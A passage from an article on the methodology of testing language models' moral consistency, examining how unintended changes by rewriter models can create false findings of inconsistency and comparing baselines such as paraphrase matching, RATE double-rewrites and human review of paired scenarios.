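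| Kilov and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Short moral stories | Are the additions irrelevant? | 30 variants | "Almost total agreement" that they are, no count |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Single sentences about fairness | Is the sentence converted correctly? | 3,850 sentences | Errors corrected, no count |
| Dycke and Gurevych | GPT-4o-mini | Research papers (not moral cases) | Is the edit minimal? | 92 variants | 79.4% minimal |
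| Dycke and Gurevych | Phi-4 | Research papers (not moral cases) | Is the meaning preserved? | 40 variants | All 40 |

An average of these results would be meaningless because half of the rows have no usable count and the others measure different things. For example, changing Tuesday to Thursday would count as an unintended change in the first row and might keep an edit from counting as minimal in the fifth, but few people would say it alters a story's meaning.

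The texts also differ in length, and a longer rewrite is more likely to contain drift even if the rate per sentence is the same. If a rewriter introduced drift into 1% of its sentences, independently of one another, about 3% of three-sentence stories and about 18% of twenty-sentence Reddit posts would contain drift. The research papers are longer still, but GPT-4o-mini edited only selected passages in them, so most of their sentences could not drift.

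Even a single count is less precise than it looks. If $\hat{p}$ is the share observed among $n$ variants, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$. For the 94 of 100 Reddit variants that passed the audit overall, the interval runs from 87.5% to 97.2%. The failure rate in the full set could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

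The interval for the rate of unintended changes is 13% to 28% based on the rater who marked 19 of the 100 variants, and 4% to 15% based on the rater who marked 8. These intervals account only for chance in which variants the researchers drew. Checking ten times as many variants would narrow both intervals but would not show which rater was right.

For the research papers, the same formula gives a range of 70% to 86% for the share of variants that are minimal. That range is probably too narrow, because the 92 variants come from only ten papers, and a paper that is difficult to edit in one variant is likely to be difficult to edit in others.

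GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, is the only rewriter in the table from 2026, and its row has no count. The others date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models preserve documents much better in Laban and colleagues' editing tests, so the older figures may be too high for current rewriters. But GPT-5.4 wrote "who works as a nurse" while following its instruction exactly.

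## How can unintended changes produce a false finding of inconsistency?

An invariance test supports a charge of inconsistency by a short argument:

1. The base case and the variant are alike in every morally relevant respect.
2. A consistent judge gives the same verdict on cases that are alike in every morally relevant respect.
3. The judged model gave different verdicts.
4. So the judged model is inconsistent.

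Researchers can observe directly that a model gives different verdicts on a scenario and its rewritten variant. These verdicts are inconsistent only if the two versions are morally equivalent, and an unintended morally relevant change makes that assumption false. For example, if the variant leaves out a patient's consent, the model has judged two different cases, and both verdicts may be right. The model could still be inconsistent, but this pair is not evidence of it.

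Software testers call this kind of error a false alarm. In an example from *AEON* (2022), an automatic edit replaced "powerful" with "terrible" in a text that a program had to classify. A program that changes its answer after that edit is working correctly. The mistake is easy to spot because the edit turned praise into criticism, but moral scenarios often have no agreed answer that would reveal a similar mistake.

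### SaGE's paraphrases

An early study of moral consistency shows how much a result can depend on step 1. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna-13b, a small open model, write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions. Eleven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, answered them. The researchers then scored how similar each model's answers were. The score is roughly 1 minus the average distance between the answers' embeddings, so identical answers score 1. No model scored above 0.681, and the researchers concluded that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent.

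The researchers instructed Vicuna not to change the meaning of the questions when paraphrasing them. They chose Vicuna after looking over its output, and they kept only paraphrases with a ParaScore above 0.8. ParaScore rewards paraphrases that are close in meaning to the original but worded differently. Human annotators compared the models' answers, not the paraphrased questions. The paper's ethics section warns that the paraphrases were "not fully monitored" by the researchers or anyone else.

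Here is an invented example of what could pass such a check:

> Should I tell my friend that her husband is cheating on her?
>
> Should I tell my friend that I suspect her husband of cheating on her?

Somebody might sensibly answer "yes" to the first question and "find out more first" to the second.

An early version of the paper, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024), includes a partial check. Bonagiri and colleagues applied their measure to the paraphrased questions as well as the answers. The questions scored 0.860 and the answers scored between 0.457 and 0.681, so the answers varied more. But an answer is usually longer than a question and has more room to vary, and an average of 0.860 could include many sets of questions in which "know" had become "suspect".

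Bonagiri and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it made a model's answers less alike when the model answered the *same* question five times, but made almost no difference when it answered five paraphrases. They inferred that inconsistency is an intrinsic property of the models. But drift could produce the same pattern, because paraphrases that differ in meaning call for different answers at any temperature.

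All these models are now obsolete, but researchers still use similarity scores. In 2026, Sauter and Schirmer used one to check that their altered base cases had kept their meaning.

### Paraphrases for frontier models

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) makes the same argument about much stronger models. The researchers gave nine frontier models three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant and must decide whether to stop a leak without waiting for legal review. Each scenario has five levels of severity, and each level has five paraphrases meant to keep every morally relevant feature and number the same. The researchers ran every combination 100 times. At a single level of severity, paraphrasing shifted the rate of one decision by up to 99 percentage points. They conclude that no model expressed a coherent policy across the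 three jobs.

Their measure of stability removes random noise. At each level of severity, they compute

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = \max\left(0,\; s^2 - \frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}\right)$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the five paraphrases' decision rates, $\bar{p}$ is their average and $n$ is the number of runs for each paraphrase. Suppose that four paraphrases say the evidence "shows" a leak and the model intervenes in 90% of runs, while a fifth says that the evidence "hints at" a leak and the model intervenes in 10%. The average is 74% and $s^2$ is 0.128. The noise correction subtracts only 0.002, so nearly all of the variance counts as instability, even though a weaker reason to act may justify acting less often.

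A shift of 99 points can't be noise when each rate comes from 100 runs. A subtle change in content is also an unlikely explanation, because any change that justified such a reversal should be obvious to anyone who read the five paraphrases side by side. Smaller shifts are more ambiguous because noise or a subtle change could more plausibly explain them.

### A formula for the flip rate

When researchers use thousands of variants, they can estimate how much drift would inflate the flip rate. Let $q$ be the share of pairs that contain drift, $a$ the flip rate on those pairs and $b$ the flip rate on clean pairs. The observed flip rate $F$ is then

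$$F = qa + (1 - q)b$$

Suppose that 10% of pairs contain drift, that the judged model flips on 60% of these, and that it flips on 8% of clean pairs purely through noise. Then

$$F = 0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.08 = 0.132$$

A researcher who assumes that no pair contains drift will compare the 13.2% flip rate with the 8% noise level and report 5.2 percentage points of inconsistency, even though this model has none beyond noise. Nearly half of its flips (6 of the 13.2 points) come from the 10% of pairs that contain drift.

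The excess over noise is $F - b = q(a - b)$, so it depends equally on how common drift is and how strongly the model responds to it. If 20% of pairs had drift and those pairs had a flip rate of 34%, the excess would be the same 5.2 points.

### How much drift would explain the viewpoint result?

When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had everyday dilemmas retold from a different viewpoint, 24.3% of verdicts flipped, compared with a noise floor of 8.3%. Libert and colleagues cite this result as evidence that verdicts flip under "content-preserving" changes of viewpoint, but omit the original paper's caveat that such rewrites can alter morally relevant details.

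Rearranging the formula gives the amount of drift that would account for the whole excess:

$$q = \frac{F - b}{a - b}$$

If the models flipped on 60% of the pairs with drift, 31% of the viewpoint variants would have to contain it. If they flipped on every such pair, 17% would be enough. The figures vary by model:

| Judged model | Viewpoint flip rate | Noise floor | Drift needed if $a$ = 0.60 | Drift needed if $a$ = 1 |
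|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.2% | 3.9% | 24% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.8% | 6.2% | 31% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.0% | 13.4% | 29% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.2% | 9.8% | 41% | 23% |
| All four | 24.3% | 8.3% | 31% | 17% |

All four models judged the same variants, so the true share with drift must be the same in every row. If drift alone explains Qwen's flips, at least 23% of the variants must contain it, and 23% would be enough only if Qwen flipped on every variant with drift. That is implausible because many of the stories are probably so one-sided that a changed detail wouldn't matter. The models blamed only the other party in more than half of the original verdicts, and just 8.9% of those verdicts flipped across all the rewrites. Drift would therefore have to be considerably more common than 23% to explain all of Qwen's flips.

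These numbers rest on several approximations. The value of $a$ is a guess. The noise floor is probably too high, and if the true rate of random flips is nearer 3%, the required shares for all four models rise from 31% and 17% to 37% and 22%. The change of question and labels lowers the required shares. If the new labels alone caused flips on enough clean pairs to raise $b$ to 15%, drift in 21% of variants would be enough with $a$ at 0.60. The formula also treats each pair as either drifted or clean, although drift varies in degree.

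Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit of 100 variants can't show whether 31% of the viewpoint variants contained drift, because it pools all eleven kinds of rewrite, only two of which change the viewpoint. If 31% of the viewpoint variants contained drift and none of the others did, the rate in an evenly mixed sample would be $0.31 \times 2/11$, or about 6%. One rater marked unintended changes in 19 of the variants and the other in 8, and either count is consistent with that much drift among the viewpoint variants or with none. Even a breakdown by type would be imprecise. If 6 of the roughly 18 viewpoint variants in an even mix contained drift, the 95% confidence interval would run from 16% to 56%.

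### False results in directional tests

In a directional test, drift can make a model look *less* responsive than it is. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the judged model cares about consent, and asks the rewriter to make the patient refuse the drug. The rewriter supplies a reason for the refusal:

> On Tuesday morning a nurse gives a patient an experimental drug. The patient, feverish and confused, has refused to take it. The patient recovers.

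A refusal should increase blame, but a confused patient may not be competent to refuse, and some readers will think the nurse was right to go ahead. If the judged model clears the nurse in both versions, the researcher will record that it ignores consent, even though the patient's confusion may have offset the refusal in the model's judgment.

Drift can also produce the expected verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a model gives no weight to outcomes, and the researcher changes the patient's recovery to death. On clean pairs the model becomes harsher 4% of the time by chance. If the rewriter also drops the patient's consent from 30% of the variants, and the model becomes harsher on 60% of those, blame rises on

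$$0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.04 = 0.208$$

or about a fifth of all pairs. The researcher will conclude that the model takes outcomes into account, at least sometimes. In fact it responded only to the missing consent.

### Why a larger sample may not help

Some unintended changes have no consistent direction. If a rewriter makes a nurse sound slightly kinder in one story and slightly colder in another, the effects on average blame tend to cancel out as the number of stories grows. They don't cancel out in a flip rate, which counts changes of verdict in either direction. For example, ten flips toward blame and ten away from it produce no net change but count as twenty flips.

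Drift that accompanies the target feature doesn't cancel out in either measure. A rewriter that has to explain a death may often add that the nurse was in a hurry, and it has no reason to add this when the patient recovers. If $\tau$ is the effect of the target feature, $\gamma$ the effect of the accompanying one, and $d$ the difference in how often the accompanying feature appears in the two versions, then

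$$\text{expected shift} = \tau + d\gamma$$

as long as the two effects simply add up. The number of stories does not appear in this formula. Suppose the death itself has no effect on the judged model, so $\tau$ is 0. Haste appears in 25% of the death variants and none of the base cases, and it makes the model's verdict harsher 40% of the time. Blame then rises on 10% of pairs. With 100 pairs, the researcher will report about 10%, give or take 6 points. With 10,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to 0.6 points, so the larger study is more certain of an effect that doesn't exist.

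The same problem appeared in a study of models' internal workings, even though people had written its prompt pairs with great care. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the parts of 14 open models that produce moral judgments. They began with 73 pairs of prompts that all ended in "is morally", and in seven of the models they found internal features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. But the word "morally" had accompanied the moral content every time, and more prompts with the same ending could not have shown which of the two the features responded to. When the researchers tested new pairs with and without the word, most of these features responded mainly to the word and much less to what the prompt was about.

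Five annotators rated 242 of the new pairs, and the researchers kept 227. Certain components of the models had about a fifth more influence on judgments of conduct, such as mocking a crying child, than on descriptions of things. But the conduct pairs were also about people, so Liga and colleagues wrote 58 more descriptive pairs, in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is at issue. At least half of the difference in influence turned out to depend on whether the phrase was about a person or a thing. The annotators had correctly confirmed which standard each pair involved, but the researchers only discovered the effect of this second feature by writing pairs that varied it separately.

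### Does the judged model notice the drift?

Drift explains a flip only if the feature that drifted affects the judged model's verdict. If consent doesn't affect a model's verdicts, the missing consent sentence can't be why the verdict changed. In the formula, $a$ then equals $b$, and the flip rate stays at $b$ no matter how common drift is.

There is good evidence that some models miss changes of meaning that people notice. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 one-sentence moral scenarios from earlier research and made small changes by hand to the wording that changed the meaning. For example, they changed "shame" to "shave" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely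 ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each. One was CENTAUR, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

| Who rated | Average change in rating | Correlation between original and reworded ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 |
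| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 |

In the scenario about the elder's beard, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. When a campaign to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners became one to release "rightfully" convicted prisoners, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35 and GPT-4o-mini's from 3.86 to 3.81.

The result is weaker for the other models. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) summarizes the result as the models giving nearly identical ratings to both versions. This fairly describes GPT-4o-mini, but Llama's and CENTAUR's ratings moved more than half as far as people's did, and their correlations did not differ significantly from people's after correction for multiple tests. Even GPT-4o-mini responded to some changes. Its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59 when traps for stray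 cats became traps for rats.

Several of the rewrites are also very strange. In one, somebody closes an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito", and in another, a man stops his wife from "interacting with aliens". The instructions told both people and models that surprising words were not errors, but a model may still have read "shave" as a misprint for "shame". Unintended changes in a rewritten dilemma are usually more natural, so a model might interpret them more easily. The study tested four older models, so it does not show whether current ones make the same mistakes.

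*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how people and five models judge someone who makes a disclosure. In four of the five models, judgments of the discloser's character depended less on whether the discloser seemed to have a competitive motive than people's judgments did. A rewrite that accidentally hinted at such a motive might therefore affect these models less than it would affect a human reader. But the same paper cites a comparison covering 156 psychology and management experiments, in which models often magnified the effects found in people, and Schröder and colleagues cite work in which changes of framing shifted models' moral judgments more than people's.

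This means researchers can't generally defend a finding of inconsistency by arguing that models are insensitive to morally relevant changes. Insensitivity is also a problem for invariance tests because it improves a model's score. If a variant accidentally turns a wrongful conviction into a rightful one, a model that misses the change will keep its verdict and be counted as stable, while a model that notices it will change its verdict and appear less consistent.

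Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's persuasion cues provide the most relevant evidence for the viewpoint result. These cues deliberately added something that could matter morally, such as an admission that the narrator often behaves this way. The same four models judged these variants, and the flip rates were only 9.1% to 12.1%. If nearly every variant contained a relevant change, those rates are estimates of $a$, far below the 0.60 assumed earlier. Since $F$ is a weighted average of $a$ and $b$, drift no stronger than one of these cues could not produce a flip rate of 24.3%, even if every viewpoint variant contained it.

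The cues may understate the effect of drift in a full retelling. They were meant only to add comments by the narrator, and the researchers told the rewriter not to alter any events. A viewpoint rewrite changes nearly every sentence and might drop a breakup, soften an insult and make an action sound less deliberate, all in the same story. Drift could explain most of the viewpoint flips only if such combinations were common and affected these models several times as much as a confession of repeated bad behavior did.

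## How can a study tell unintended changes from real inconsistency?

A model's verdict may change between a base case and its variant because of chance, the different wording, an unintended morally relevant change, or the feature the study meant to change. Researchers can separate some of these causes by having the model judge the same text again, a paraphrase, or a variant that the rewriter has changed back. None of these comparisons can show that a particular pair contains an unintended change, so someone has to read both versions to check.

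### Judging the same text again

Having a model judge the same text repeatedly shows how much its answers vary by chance. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) used this method on medical advice. The study gave two Llama 3.1 models 100 patient descriptions from the MedPerturb benchmark and asked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The descriptions came with four kinds of change: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language such as "maybe", and adding colorful language such as exclamations.

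That makes 24 combinations of model, question and change. For each one, the researchers collected ten answers to every original description and ten to its altered version. They then shuffled each set of 20 answers thousands of times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. The observed difference was significantly larger in 14 of the 24.

This rules out sampling noise as the whole explanation in those 14, but the models might still have responded to gender or tone, to the new words, or to something else that changed along with them.

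The result also depends on how much a model's answers vary from one reading to the next. On one question, the gender swap shifted both models' answers by almost the same amount, but the shift was distinguishable from noise only in the larger model, whose answers varied less. In a moral test, a model could therefore look more sensitive to a rewrite just because its answers vary less.

### The paraphrase baseline

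A researcher can't change a feature of a text without changing its words. To make a patient female, for example, a researcher can replace every "he" with "she" or add the line "gender: female", and a model may respond differently to the two edits. Yang and colleagues therefore call every such edit a *compound treatment*, a term from causal inference for an intervention that combines several changes, in this case to the feature and to the words that express it. "The effect of gender" then has no single value, because it depends on which edit the researcher chose.

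They address this by measuring how much rewording alone changes a model's answers. For each text, they make the targeted edit and, separately, a paraphrase meant to preserve the meaning. They count the targeted edit as having its own effect only if it changes the model's answers more than the paraphrase does.

The targeted edit and the paraphrase it is compared with should be about the same size, because models respond more to larger edits. The smaller Llama model changed its answer about whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when GPT-5.2 paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a description, and in 14% of cases when it paraphrased 60%. So the researchers calculate the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes and give GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to paraphrase a similar share. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed one token, and the matching paraphrase changed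 "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

They then compare the two edits text by text:

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

Here $p_i$ is the original text, $p_i'$ is the text with the targeted edit and $p_i''$ is the paraphrase. The function $d$ measures how far the model's answer probabilities move, from 0 for no movement to 1 for a complete reversal. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of their measures, gives a $d$ of about 0.02, even though the answer doesn't flip. A paired t-test then checks whether the average $\Delta_i$ is further above zero than chance would explain. Pairing helps because with some texts the model's answers shift after any edit, which raises both terms.

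### Results on medical questions and biographies

The researchers first tried this on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender had no clinical relevance. The smaller of two DeepSeek-R1 models changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after a gender swap and on 14.1% after a paraphrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A researcher who had tested only the gender swap might have reported that the patient's gender changed about 15% of the model's answers. For the larger model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference, so the paraphrase baseline did not account for all of the changes after the gender swap.

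In the MedPerturb data, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved colorful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender. Of the 14 combinations that had exceeded sampling noise, 12 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Some of that drop may be because the two comparisons use different measures and the paraphrase comparison is stricter. With only 100 descriptions, the tests could also have missed real effects.

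The method does detect effects that are large or consistent enough. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. They also found gender bias when two Qwen3 models classified people as professors or nurses from their biographies. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 38%. But these models were usually so certain that gender swaps flipped the answer only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

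The bias in the biographies was clearest when the researchers measured its direction. Comparing only the sizes of changes can miss a bias that is always in the same direction. In another test, Llama 3.1 70B was more favorable to Black people than to otherwise identical white people in a set of decision scenarios, by an average of 1.00 in log-odds. This difference was not significant against the paraphrase baseline, because paraphrasing changed the answers by similar amounts. But paraphrasing might raise some answers and lower others, while changing the person's race from white to Black raised them on average.

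None of these texts is a moral case. The researchers chose questions whose correct answer should not depend on gender or race, while a moral verdict often should depend on consent or intention. The results show that rewording can account for much of an apparent effect, but they don't show how often rewording changes a moral verdict.

### Drift that the baseline does not remove

The paraphrase baseline controls for sensitivity to wording, but not for unintended changes that the targeted rewrite introduces, because the paraphrase wouldn't be expected to contain them.

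In the earlier example, a quarter of the death variants also say that the nurse was in a hurry, and a model that ignores the death becomes harsher on 10% of pairs because of the haste. Subtracting the flip rate for paraphrases of the base case would not remove those 10 points, because the paraphrases never mention haste. Matching the length of the edits would not help either, because "in a hurry" matters more than most three-word changes.

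Subtracting a paraphrase baseline can also hide the inconsistency that an invariance test is meant to find. Yang and colleagues treat a model's response to paraphrases as background because they want to know whether the model responds to gender in particular. But if paraphrases of a moral story preserve its meaning, every flip beyond sampling noise is an inconsistency. A model that flips on 20% of viewpoint rewrites and 20% of paraphrases is inconsistent, even though it isn't especially sensitive to viewpoint.

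Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's viewpoint rewrites of Reddit dilemmas changed far more of the text than their surface edits did, so some of the gap between the two flip rates may reflect the amount of rewording. A baseline matched for the amount of rewording would at least show whether changing the viewpoint has any added effect on the flip rate, but a good match would be hard to produce. For edits that changed over 20% of the tokens, GPT-5.2 came within half a percentage point of the target in only 43 of 196 attempts to build a baseline, and it fell short in the rest.

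### Paraphrases that drift

A paraphrase can also change the case. In one of the MedPerturb descriptions, a woman writes that her arms sometimes ache after she sneezes and asks, "Should I be worried?!" The colorful version changed so many tokens that GPT-5.2 had to write a much longer paraphrase to come close to the same number of changes. The paraphrase adds that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and ends by asking whether she should "consider this urgent". A doctor could reasonably answer the paraphrase differently from the original.

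A moral paraphrase can drift with far fewer words, as in the earlier example that turned a known affair into a suspected one.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases may not preserve meaning and note that this makes their test conservative. Paraphrases that change the meaning flip more answers, so a targeted edit has to flip even more to stand out. A study with poor paraphrases could therefore miss a real effect of viewpoint. If the paraphrases and the targeted edits contain equally frequent and equally serious unintended changes, the difference between their flip rates will be correct, but both rates will be too high.

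### Rewriting the rewrite

Another approach is to let the rewriter make its off-target changes to both texts in a comparison. Reber and colleagues do this in RATE, a method for measuring how much a feature such as length affects a reward model's score. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. A rewriter that lengthens a text may also fix its typos, and the score may rise for that reason. So they have the rewriter shorten the lengthened text again, then compare the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so only the length should differ.

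Let $w$ be 1 if the original text $y$ has the feature and 0 if it does not. $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ is a rewrite that adds the feature, $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ is a rewrite that removes it, and $R$ is the score. For each text, RATE takes the difference

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } w = 0 \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \end{cases}$$

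and the average of these differences is the estimated effect of the feature.

Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average under two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's off-target changes follow the same pattern in both directions, so that it is no more likely to fix typos when lengthening a text than when shortening it. The other is that these changes raise or lower the score by the same amount whether or not the target feature is present. The score is then a sum $f(W, Z) + g(\xi)$, where $W$ is the target feature, $Z$ is everything the rewriter leaves alone and $\xi$ is everything it may disturb. The expected difference between the two rewrites is

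$$f(1,Z) + E[g(\xi)] - f(0,Z) - E[g(\xi)] = f(1,Z) - f(0,Z)$$

The off-target term drops out without anyone having to list what the rewriter changed.

To test RATE, the researchers measured how beginning with a vowel affects a film review's score. The true effect should be zero. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of 0. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

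For reward models in actual use, simply comparing the scores of longer and shorter answers suggested a strong preference for length, but RATE's estimates of that preference were much smaller. The researchers suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artifact of the simpler comparison.

### A change that cancels and one that does not

One example in the RATE paper contains a change that could matter in a moral story. When GPT-4o had to make a review begin with a vowel, it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". When it then changed the opening back, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contain the breakup, so its effect cancels out when RATE compares them.

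The same can happen with the nurse. Suppose the rewriter changes the outcome to death and then back to recovery, and returns these two texts:

> On Tuesday morning a nurse gives a patient an experimental drug. The patient has agreed to take it. The patient dies.
>
> On Tuesday morning a nurse gives a patient an experimental drug. The patient has agreed to take it. The patient recovers.

Neither the variant nor the second rewrite says that the patient had read about the risks. Suppose a judged model gives the nurse 2 points of blame in the base case, adds 1 point for a death and adds 1.5 points if the patient may not have known the risks. The variant scores 4.5, so comparing it with the base case gives an effect of 2.5 for the death. The second rewrite scores 3.5, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 1.

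Now suppose the rewriter explains each outcome:

In two versions of a scenario, a nurse gives a patient an experimental drug on Tuesday morning, after the patient has read about the risks and agreed to take it. In the first, the nurse is in a hurry and the patient dies. In the second, the nurse is careful and the patient recovers.

If haste adds 2 points and care removes 1, these texts score 5 and 1. RATE gives an effect of 4, which is further from the true effect than the 3 points from comparing the variant with the base case. The rewriter adds haste to explain a death and care to explain a recovery, so its off-target changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, which violates RATE's first assumption. Such changes are likely in moral stories, where features such as bad outcomes and carelessness often occur together.

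Lost details are a less obvious problem. One pass can fix all the typos in a text, leaving none for a second pass, but deletions can accumulate. If each rewrite has a 30% chance of dropping the consent sentence, it will be missing from 30% of the first rewrites and 51% of the second. If losing that sentence adds 2 points of blame, RATE will underestimate the effect of the death by 0.42 points.

A change that appears in both rewrites may not cancel out if moral features interact. In the earlier example, blame is carelessness multiplied by the badness of the outcome, which is 1 for recovery and 3 for death. If the nurse is careful, her carelessness score is 0 and the outcome makes no difference to her blame. If both rewrites make her careless, with a score of 2, the difference in blame between death and recovery becomes $2 \times 3 - 2 \times 1 = 4$.

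RATE also estimates the average shift in a score, not how often verdicts flip. If a change of viewpoint makes a model harsher on half of the stories and equally more lenient on the other half, RATE will give an effect of zero, even though the model is very unstable. Using RATE on moral verdicts would require a numerical score, such as a blame rating or the probability of a guilty verdict, and would show only whether the feature raises or lowers that score on average. We can only infer that RATE would work on such scores, because its results come from reward models. Its tests with a known answer involved typos and length, which are much simpler than consent or intention.

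The second rewrite can still serve as a check. It should have the same target feature as the base case, so any morally relevant difference between the two is drift. A reviewer who sees "girlfriend" in one and "ex-girlfriend" in the other doesn't have to work out whether the instruction called for the change. Making both rewrites is also cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

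### Non-moral control pairs

Researchers can also compare moral pairs with pairs in which a non-moral standard changes. Liga and colleagues used such pairs to search for the parts of language models that produce moral judgments. One pair contrasts inspecting a tent before a camping trip with forgetting it, a matter of prudence. Another contrasts greeting the host of a party with avoiding the host, a matter of manners. If part of a model responds as strongly to these pairs as to cruelty or theft, it isn't specifically moral.

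The comparison is fair only if the pairs have the same form. For their first search, Liga and colleagues added 189 non-moral pairs in which the two versions differed by 7.7 tokens on average, compared with 4.2 for the moral pairs. The two versions began with different words in 81% of the added pairs, but in only 1% of the moral pairs. Larger edits tend to produce larger changes inside a model, so this mismatch made specifically moral effects harder to find. If the moral pairs had contained the longer edits, the comparison could have shown a moral effect where none existed. The researchers still found internal features that changed more for the moral pairs. They treat this as evidence that such features exist, but not as a measure of how much of the model's processing is moral.

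A mismatch in form can make parts of a model seem more specific to moral judgment than they are. In a study of one small Llama model, the components tested had on average 2.25 times as much influence on answers about moral pairs as on answers about descriptions of things such as the weather. But the descriptions also had a different ending and different answer words. When the researchers instead used non-moral judgments with the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs, the ratio fell to 1.03.

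Their main tests therefore used new pairs whose versions differed by only one to three tokens, with edits of similar size and position in the moral and non-moral pairs. A study of moral verdicts could do the same to test whether a model overreacts to small changes in general. But a non-moral control pair, such as the one about a tent, can't show that the rewrite of the nurse scenario dropped the sentence about consent.

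### Asking people to read both versions

Even among these carefully matched pairs, some lacked the intended contrast. In the study by Liga and colleagues, five annotators saw both versions without knowing what each pair was meant to test. They said which version was better, how much worse the other one was, and how much the difference concerned morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed with the intended answers. In the 15 pairs they dropped, including 9 of the 89 moral ones, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one, a problem that counting tokens would not have revealed.

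The annotators agreed almost perfectly about which version was better (0.977, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less about which standard was at stake (0.738). People can agree on how two versions compare without agreeing on why. A pair that produces the expected verdicts may therefore still contain drift, because readers may think something other than the target feature explains those verdicts.

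These annotators were comparing short phrases that were supposed to differ in value. For an invariance test, the most useful question is whether the *verdict* should change. Asking only whether there are unintended changes mixes a new day of the week with a missing consent sentence. A study could show people the base case and the variant, ask the same moral question that the model answered, and then ask whether the right answer to it is the same for both. The possible results are:

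| Readers think the verdict should | The model's verdict stays the same | The model's verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | The model is consistent on this pair | The model is inconsistent on this pair, unless the change is noise |
| Change | The model missed the difference or gives it too little weight | The model may be responding correctly |

The readers need to check pairs where the model kept its verdict as well as pairs where it changed its verdict. If they check only the changed verdicts, the study can remove false findings of inconsistency but will miss cases where the model kept its verdict despite a morally relevant change. The readers also shouldn't know the model's verdicts, since knowing that a verdict changed might prompt them to look for a difference that explains it.

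Showing people both versions can affect their answers. Someone who notices a missing sentence may assume it matters, or may dismiss it to seem consistent. A study can include pairs in which only the day changed to see how often readers object to a harmless edit. It can also give each version to a separate group and compare the groups' verdicts, as Schröder and colleagues did with their reworded scenarios. But a difference between the groups doesn't show that the verdict should change, because people can be inconsistent too, for example when the order of the facts sways them.

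### When readers disagree

Some disagreements come from careless reading. If one reader missed that the consent sentence was gone, the researcher can point out the difference and ask again. This might have resolved some of the disagreement in the Reddit audit, where the two raters marked almost entirely different variants.

Other differences in verdict come from what readers assume about details the story leaves out, such as whether the hospital obtained the patient's signature. Readers might give the same verdict if the story stated the missing detail, so the researcher should ask what they assumed, then fix or drop the variant.

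Readers may also agree on every detail of the original and the rewrite but disagree about morality, for example about whether luck should affect blame. More careful reading won't resolve that disagreement, and a majority vote doesn't make the minority unreasonable. If a model changes its verdict between the two versions, the change can't show that the model is inconsistent, because a reasonable judge could change the verdict too. It doesn't rule out inconsistency either, since the model may have changed its verdict for some other reason.

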